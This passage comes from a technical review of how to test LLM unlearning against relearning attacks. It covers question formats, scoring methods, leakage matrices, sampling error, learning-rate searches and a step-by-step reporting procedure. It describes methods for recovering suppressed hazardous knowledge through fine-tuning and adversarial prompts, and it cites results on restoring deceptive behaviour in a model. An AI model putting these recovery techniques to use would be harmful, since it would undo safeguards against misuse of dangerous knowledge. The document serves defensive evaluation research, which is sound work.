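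That overall score was about 30% for RMU, twice the figure that Doshi and Stickland report. The scores differ because Doshi and Stickland counted unusable responses as wrong, while Jang and colleagues gave them the 25% expected from guessing. If the RMU model left 63% of the questions unanswered, that credit would add almost 16 points to Doshi and Stickland's 14.6%, bringing it to about 30%. A reader who missed this difference in scoring could attribute the gap to fine-tuning.

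Letter scoring avoids the problem because it compares the probabilities of the four letters, regardless of what the model would have written. Jang and colleagues found that letter scores closely tracked the scores from written responses. If the models had known the correct letter but failed to write it, the letter scores should have been clearly higher. Unlearning had therefore disrupted the choice of letter itself. But neither measure would detect knowledge that the model could express only in prose.

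### The same facts in six formats

Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility on TOFU in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*. They kept its open questions and presented the same facts in five other formats: multiple-choice questions, sentences to complete, analogies, odd-one-out questions, and comprehension questions with a passage containing the answer. The table shows Llama 2 7B's results for ten authors that it learned about and then unlearned with gradient difference. "Untaught" is the model before it learned about any of the authors.

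| Test | Untaught | Taught | After 24 unlearning steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question (word overlap) | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Four-choice question (accuracy) | 59.0% | 65.0% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence completion (probability) | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Analogy (accuracy) | 37.0% | 40.5% | 37.0% | 33.5% |
| Odd one out (accuracy) | 22.5% | 21.0% | 22.5% | 20.5% |
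| Comprehension (word overlap) | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

After 24 steps, sentence completion still shows about four fifths of what teaching had added, even though the model's scores on open and multiple-choice questions are back at their untaught level, which would suggest that the facts have gone. Six more steps remove most of the remaining gain in sentence completion, but they also ruin the model's answers to comprehension questions, which only require it to find the answer in the text it is given. Its very low score on open questions at that point therefore reflects damage to its writing as well as any loss of facts.

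Another weakness of the multiple-choice version is that a model trained on facts about the authors scores only six points higher than one that wasn't, and with 200 questions the standard error is over three points. Odd-one-out questions don't separate the two models at all. Adding a format helps only if it can detect the knowledge, which an evaluator can check by comparing the original model's score with that of a model never trained on the facts.

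Individual answers also varied with the question format. Asked where an invented geologist had studied, one unlearned model chose the wrong letter and answered the open question by repeating the word "love", but it correctly completed the sentence with "the University of Cambridge". Asked about the same geologist's books, it chose the right letter but completed the sentence incorrectly.

Joshi and colleagues did not fine-tune the unlearned models, but their results show how a relearning test could produce *false robustness*, in which raw text restores knowledge that a letter-based test misses. The experiment with fictional capitals makes this more plausible. Qian and colleagues scored all their models on multiple-choice questions, so the advantage they found for raw text might have been larger with a test in prose.

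The questions may also cover material that is not in the recovery text. *SHRED* (2026) searched WMDP's collections of text for keywords from the correct answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were coincidences. Fine-tuning on the cybersecurity text could therefore restore much of what that text contains but barely change the exam score. Questions written from held-out documents in the same collection would be a fairer test.

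### A test based on compression

Feng and colleagues also tried a measure of memorization that needs no fine-tuning. For an answer $y$, they search for the shortest string $x^*$ that makes the model produce it, and calculate

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

the *adversarial compression ratio*. If a string of four tokens produces an answer of ten, the ratio is 2.5. A high ratio suggests that the answer was stored in the model, because so short a string has little room for it.

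They applied the search to the original Zephyr-7B and to versions unlearned with RMU and NPO, using 100 questions from each WMDP subject. An attempt succeeded if the string was shorter than a limit set for each task.

| Task | RMU compared with the original | NPO compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Make the right letter the most probable of the four | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
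| Make the right letter the most probable of all tokens | Far fewer, by slightly more than NPO | Far fewer |
| Make the model write the right answer | Fewer | More |

The two methods look about equally good on the letter tasks, while on the writing task NPO seems to have made the knowledge easier to extract. But the median ratio for written answers in biology was 2.50 for the original model, 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO, so by this measure both methods made extraction harder.

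We probably can't learn much from the four-letter task. Its strings had up to five tokens, which can carry about 75 bits, and picking one of four letters takes only two. A string might therefore push a model towards the right letter whether or not the model has the knowledge to answer. Searching for strings that produce a *wrong* letter would show how often this happens.

### Grading free answers

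Free generation is closest to what most attackers want from a model, but somebody has to grade the results. Word overlap is the grading method that takes the least work. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tested it and eleven other measures on 30 small models trained on a set of TOFU facts in various formats and 30 that were not. When one model from each group was compared, word overlap gave the higher score to the model trained on the facts in 79% of pairs. The figure was 92% for *extraction strength*, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extends the comparison to 20 measures and gives the top rank to its own, which is based on the model's activations instead of its answers.

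The grading method matters less when answers are short and specific. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* measured how much relearning had recovered by searching for the author's name, measuring similarity of meaning, and having GPT-4o judge the answers. The three sets of scores had correlations above 0.99. Scores would probably differ more between methods if the answers were explanations of a laboratory procedure.

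Evaluators usually score a single answer, generated by taking the model's most probable token at each step. *Leak@k* (2025) instead samples $k$ answers and scores the most revealing one. If a model reveals a fact in 5% of its answers, the usual procedure will probably miss it, but at least one of 20 samples will reveal it with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. An attacker can sample as often as they like. However, more samples also make a lucky guess more likely, so evaluators should compare the result with the same number of samples from a model that never knew the facts.

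### The leakage matrix

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a *cross-format leakage matrix*, which shows how much suppressed information a model reveals in each of several formats. They don't specify how recovery data should enter it. For a relearning test, the natural layout has a row for each recovery format and a column for each scoring method:

| Recovery data | Letter | Answer text | Free generation |
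|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | | | |
| Raw text | | | |
| Open questions | | | |
| Multiple-choice questions | | | |
| Paraphrases | | | |
| Benign data | | | |

Each cell gives $R(f,s)$ along with the reference models' scores under the same scoring method. The columns can't be compared without those reference scores, because guessing scores 25% when the model answers by letter and almost nothing in free generation. All columns should use the same held-out facts, which means leaving out items that work only as multiple-choice questions.

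Comparing the three scores can help distinguish false recovery from false robustness. If fine-tuning on multiple-choice data raises only the letter score, false recovery is likely. If fine-tuning on raw text raises the free-generation score or the text score while the letter score stays near chance, a letter-based test would have produced false robustness.

Adding a scoring method (a column) to the template takes less work than adding a recovery format (a row), because it doesn't require another fine-tuning run. The evaluator can score each fine-tuned model in all three ways, so filling the template's 18 cells takes only five fine-tuning runs of the unlearned model. An evaluator who can test only one recovery format can still fill in its whole row.

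## Combining several formats into one verdict on robustness

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to reduce a completed leakage matrix to a single answer. If the safeguard must withstand deliberate attacks, that answer should rest on the format that recovers the most, because an attacker can choose the format. Identifying that format takes care, because the highest score in a large matrix may be due to chance or to data that taught the model the answers.

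### Why the strongest format decides

If the evaluator measures each $R(f)$ correctly, the highest value across several formats is only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, just like the result from a single format. Testing another format can raise that bound but never lower it.

Averaging over formats would hide a serious weakness. Suppose fine-tuning on raw text restores an unlearned model's accuracy to 60%, while four other formats leave it at 25%. An attacker can choose raw text and reach 60%, but the average of 32% would make the safeguard look fairly good.

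If fine-tuning on even one format restores the knowledge, that is enough to refute a claim that unlearning removed it. Failure on every tested format doesn't prove the claim, because an untested format might still work. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, fine-tuning on forget and retain data together recovered far more from an RMU model than fine-tuning on either alone, so even the highest score from separate tests can underestimate what an attacker could recover by combining data.

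The worst case matters less when nobody is attacking. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes settings with motivated attackers from those in which a developer mainly wants to prevent accidental misuse. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on their own documents should give most weight to the formats those customers use.

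### When the highest score is too high

Evaluators never see $R(f)$ itself, only a measurement $\hat R(f)$ that includes some luck. Even if each measurement is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{f}\hat R(f)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{f}R(f).$$

In Qian and colleagues' six runs of SimNPO on WMDP, the unlearned model recovered to an average of 50.8% when fine-tuned on questions and 50.5% when fine-tuned on raw text. Taking the better format in each run raises the average to 52.0%. For layered SimNPO, the two formats average 41.8% and 41.7%, and taking the better one in each run gives 43.3%. Some of the differences between formats within a run may be real, but chance alone could easily produce differences of this size.

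The highest score exaggerates recovery more as the number of attempts grows. Five formats, six learning rates and eight saved checkpoints give 240 scores. On 245 four-choice questions, a model answering at random averages 25%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the 240 scores were independent, the highest would average about 33%. Checkpoints from the same run have similar scores, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but it could still be mistaken for slight recovery.

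Worst-case scoring of individual questions carries the same risk. Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails all 15 paraphrases of a question, each asked with and without unrelated examples before it. Compared with asking once, this raised measured accuracy by 31 points for the original Llama model and by up to 43 points for unlearned ones. The procedure works because the answers are names, dates and places that a model is unlikely to guess. If each guess had a 1% chance of being right, at least one of 15 independent guesses would be correct 14% of the time, compared with 99% of the time if the model were guessing among four options.

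Singh and colleagues also added fill-in-the-blank questions and questions with hints, which raised the worst-case score by one point for one of six unlearning methods and did not change it for the other five. A few well-chosen question formats may therefore reveal nearly everything that a long list would.

Leaked answers are a more serious problem than luck, because the maximum score tends to come from whichever test leaks the most. *Distance Is Not Enough* includes an attack on TOFU in which the recovery data contain the forgotten examples. The table shows extraction strength, where 1 means the model can produce the whole answer unaided.

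| Passes through the data | Model retrained without the facts | Model unlearned with RMU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.810 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.634 |

The highest raw score comes after ten passes, when the data have also taught the retrained model a good deal. The difference between the models is largest after five. (It narrows later partly because the RMU model can't score above 1.) An evaluator should therefore subtract the reference model's score before looking for the maximum:

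$$X(f)=A_{\text{unlearned}}(f)-A_{\text{never knew}}(f),$$

where both accuracies come after the same fine-tuning on format $f$. The verdict then depends on $\max_f X(f)$.

This differs from the leakage formula of Fazel and colleagues, which compares how much each model gained. Gains can mislead if unlearning failed. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports adding random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was 56.2% before fine-tuning on retain data and 53.5% afterwards, so it looked perfectly robust when judged by its gain. But the original model had scored 58.3%, so the noise had removed almost nothing. Comparing final scores with those of a model that never had the knowledge would have revealed this.

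### A ranking that depends on the format

Qian and colleagues' three-fold WMDP experiment shows that testing in only one format can change the choice of safeguard. The table repeats the averages calculated earlier for four of the methods and adds the higher of each pair. Lower scores mean a more robust safeguard.

| Method | Questions | Raw text | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered RMU | 38.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
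| Layered SimNPO | 41.8% | 41.7% | 41.8% |
| RMU | 42.5% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| SimNPO | 50.8% | 50.5% | 50.8% |

A developer who tested only with questions would choose layered RMU. Layered SimNPO does better with raw text and has the better worst case, but it lost slightly more general ability. It scored 55% on MMLU, compared with 57% for layered RMU and 58% for the original model.

The benefit of layering can also depend on the format. For RMU, layering lowers recovery by 4.0 points with questions but only 0.8 with raw text, while for SimNPO it lowers recovery by about 9 points with either. RMU-Split, which uses a different random direction for each fold, changes the most between formats. It would rank second in the table with questions, at 39.0%, but last with raw text, at 50.8%.

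The difference between formats can be larger for a single pair of folds than on average. When the attacker relearned fold B and the evaluator tested fold A, Qian and colleagues' recovery rate for layered RMU relative to ordinary RMU was 0.42 with questions and 0.88 with raw text. Layering therefore appeared to prevent 58% of the recovery with questions and 12% with raw text.

### Which differences exceed sampling error

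Each fold has about 245 questions. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p=0.45$ and $n=245$, the standard error is 3.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. The margin for the difference between two such results is nearly 9 points.

The averages are more precise because they cover all 735 questions. The evaluator scores each fold twice, once after the attacker has relearned each of the other two folds, so every question has two scores. These two scores are likely to agree, so it is cautious to count each question only once. This gives a standard error of 1.8 points for an average and a margin of 5.1 points for a difference between two averages.

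| Comparison | Difference in points | Exceeds 5.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text and questions, RMU-Split | 11.8 | Yes |
| SimNPO with and without layering, questions | 9.0 | Yes |
| SimNPO with and without layering, raw text | 8.8 | Yes |
| Raw text and questions, layered RMU | 8.0 | Yes |
| Raw text and questions, RMU | 4.8 | No |
| Layered RMU and layered SimNPO, raw text | 4.8 | No |
| RMU with and without layering, questions | 4.0 | No |
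| Layered RMU and layered SimNPO, questions | 3.3 | No |
| RMU with and without layering, raw text | 0.8 | No |

The data therefore don't settle whether layered RMU or layered SimNPO is better in either format. The evidence that format affects the two methods differently is a little stronger. The difference between them moves by 8.2 points, from 3.3 in favour of layered RMU to 4.8 against it, which exceeds the margin of about 7 points for such a change. But this is one of many comparisons that a reader could pick out of the results, so it needs to be replicated. The benefit of layering for RMU shrinks by 3.2 points, which could easily be chance.

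These margins are probably too wide, because they are calculated as if the models had answered different questions. A paired comparison, which uses only the questions on which two models disagree, is more precise. If two models disagreed on 20% of the 735 questions, the margin would be about 3.2 points instead of 5.1, and most of the doubtful differences in the table would exceed it. Readers can make this calculation only if the evaluator publishes each model's result on each question.

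Ratios are much noisier than the accuracies behind them. The recovery rates of 0.42 and 0.88 each have a margin of error of nearly 0.5, so the change between them is within the error. Layered RMU's accuracy recovered to 31% with questions and 44% with raw text, and this 13-point difference exceeds its margin of error of 8.5 points.

None of these margins includes variation between training runs, which can be large. When Rosati and colleagues repeated a relearning attack on a model unlearned with a version of gradient difference, the model's final accuracy was 57.4%, plus or minus 6.7 points. Qian and colleagues report one result for each combination of method, folds and format.

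### Rankings that come from the learning rate

Qian and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every attack. Rosati and colleagues' results show why this choice may matter. They ran relearning attacks at several learning rates on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each protected by one of nine existing defences, and measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows five of the defences.

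| Defence | Before relearning | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5\times10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% | 57.4% | 61.6% |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 49.9% | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 62.1% |

At the lowest learning rate, the nine defences differ by up to 30 points, and TAR appears to resist the attack almost completely after 510 steps. At $10^{-5}$, all nine score within three points of one another, and TAR has the highest score in the table. The ranking at the lowest rate therefore mainly reflects how quickly each safeguard fails. Qian and colleagues attacked a different model, but their question runs used the same low rate and a similar number of updates, so their ranking could have the same weakness.

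Rosati and colleagues' theory explains why no single learning rate suits every test. For gradient descent on a smooth loss, the best rate is $\eta=1/L$, where $L$ is a bound on how sharply the loss curves. Some defences increase the curvature, which forces an attacker to take smaller steps. The curvature also depends on the data, because the data define the loss. A rate that suits multiple-choice questions may therefore be much too low or too high for raw text.

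### Recovery data in recent tests of defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and the table shows what recovery data they used for seven defences from 2025 and 2026. Six are designed to remove facts, while the seventh, from *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), is designed to remove a model's tendency to deceive.

| Defence | Recovery data | Compares prose with questions on the same facts? |
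|---|---|---|
| Layered unlearning (Qian and colleagues) | Multiple-choice questions, raw text | Yes |
| JensUn (Singh and colleagues) | Open questions on unrelated facts, the retain set or part of the forget set | No |
| Paraphrased forget set (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*) | Open questions | No |
| *RepSelect* | Short prose paraphrases | No |
| Minor component unlearning (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*) | Short statements | No |
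| Forget-retain pruning (*Distance Is Not Enough*) | Six mixtures on TOFU, mostly open questions; retain data only on WMDP and news | No |
| Contrastive forget sets (*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*) | Four sources of example pairs, benign data | No |

Only one of the seven papers compares prose with questions. In its three-fold WMDP experiment, the average for RMU-Split was 12 points higher with raw text than with questions. The seven papers are not a random sample, but they suggest that most tests still use a single format.

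Several of these tests vary the source of the data widely, which is useful but doesn't replace varying the format. Varying the source can also distract from the amount of data. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* attacks a hardened version of the reasoning model QwQ with pairs from the forget set, pairs on unseen questions, and pairs that show sycophancy. After ten pairs from any of these sources, no more than 4% of held-out responses were deceptive. After 25 pairs from the forget set, about 85% were. This safeguard would have passed a test that used only ten pairs from each source.

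Minor component unlearning avoids making changes in the directions that relearning reverses most easily. The evidence for it has a different weakness, which is that the test uses only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, a held-out fifth of 203 and 144. If each answer were marked right or wrong, an accuracy near 30% would have margins of error of roughly 14 and 17 points. The paper instead averages the probability of the correct answer, which reduces the noise by an unknown amount. Adding minor component unlearning to the strongest existing method lowered accuracy after relearning by 5.6 points on cybersecurity and 3.3 points on biology.

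Neither improvement is convincing alone. The more persuasive evidence is that the defence reduced the rise in accuracy during relearning in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The paper also tests a stronger attack, which trains the model to match the original's activations, and the defence resisted it well. But an evaluator would still have to fine-tune on questions to find out whether the improvement depends on the format.

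### A procedure for testing and reporting

The following steps allow for both kinds of error, the recovery that a narrow test misses and the recovery that a large search exaggerates.

1. Fix the comparison in advance. Choose the formats, the scoring method and the largest acceptable loss of general ability before any fine-tuning. Write the same facts in each format that covers the suppressed subject, and leave the same held-out facts out of all of them.

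2. Give every format the same maximum number of steps, and save the model at regular intervals. Yoon and colleagues showed how unequal steps can create an apparent advantage. *Distance Is Not Enough* provides another example. One pass through the forget set left a small RMU model's extraction strength at 0.038, while one pass through the forget and retain sets together raised it to 0.461. But the combined set has ten times as many examples. A pass through the retain set alone, which is nearly as large, reached only 0.039, so the forgotten examples clearly matter. Ten passes through the forget set would show whether they are enough by themselves.

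3. Search for a learning rate separately for each format. For that RMU model, doubling the rate from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ raised extraction strength after the combined attack from 0.047 to 0.461. It peaked at 0.611 with a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and fell to 0.134 at $10^{-4}$. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the evaluator should widen the search. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, needs a check as well. At a rate of $10^{-4}$, plain gradient descent recovered nothing from this model, while one called Adagrad reached 0.597.

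4. Choose and score on different questions. Qian and colleagues reported the best epoch according to the same questions that they used for the final score. An evaluator can instead divide the held-out facts in half, choose the format, learning rate and checkpoint on one half, and score that choice on the other. Swapping the halves and averaging the two scores makes use of every question. If noise leads to a poor choice, the result will be slightly too low, but this error is usually smaller than the exaggeration it replaces.

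5. Run controls for each format. Besides the original model and one that never knew the facts, include a third with a safeguard that is known to be weak, which shows whether the attack works at all. *Distance Is Not Enough* leaves out attacks that recovered little from every model, on the grounds that they reveal nothing about robustness. But if every model in a comparison had a strong safeguard, this rule would discard real evidence. A model known to be weak avoids that problem.

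6. Limit the loss of general ability, both before and after the attack. In one test on Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent looked almost perfect, with accuracy on cybersecurity questions of 24.3% before fine-tuning on retain data and 25.4% afterwards. RMU went from 27.0% to 42.4%. But gradient ascent had also reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.6% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* adds that models which unlearning had barely changed also gained little. After the attack, the limit excludes runs in which fine-tuning itself ruined the model.

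7. Repeat the strongest attack a few times, and publish the results for every format along with the worst case.

An invented example shows what the last step adds. Suppose an evaluator has 245 held-out questions and obtains these scores:

| Recovery data | Unlearned model | Model that never knew | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Questions | 48% | 40% | 8 |
| Retain set | 38% | 31% | 7 |

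Questions give the highest accuracy, but raw text gives the strongest evidence of surviving knowledge. With a margin of about 9 points, the evaluator could conclude that raw text recovered suppressed knowledge and that the other two results are uncertain. If all three had been close to zero, the evaluator should have concluded that none of these formats recovered a measurable amount within the step limit. Reporting the formats and the limit, rather than just the word "robust", would let readers see which attacks remained untried.

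### Which formats to keep on a small budget

With three formats and four learning rates, the procedure takes 12 fine-tuning runs of the unlearned model. The three reference models add nine more if the evaluator fine-tunes them only at the chosen settings.

For unlearning, an evaluator who can run only two formats should keep raw text and questions, both covering part of the forget set. Across the 14 combinations of method and dataset in Qian and colleagues' three-fold experiments, using only raw text would have fallen short of the stronger format by 0.7 points on average and 6.0 at most. Using only questions would have fallen short by 6.2 points on average and 15.3 at most. Raw text is therefore the better first choice, but it isn't sufficient, because Deeb and Roger found that training on whole multiple-choice items recovered more than training on plain text. For the same reason, the question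 runs should compute the loss on the whole item.

The third format should be benign. It will often recover less than the other two, but any recovery is easier to interpret because the data contain none of the suppressed facts. The developer's retain set is a good default. If the developer unlearned with questions, the evaluator should include some that follow the same patterns but ask about other facts. In TOFU, such questions restored names that questions about the forgotten authors did not.

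Evaluators can test paraphrases of the raw text later, unless the developer unlearned on paraphrases. Paraphrases are prose about the same facts as the raw text, so training on them is less likely than training on questions or benign data to recover capabilities that training on the raw text did not.
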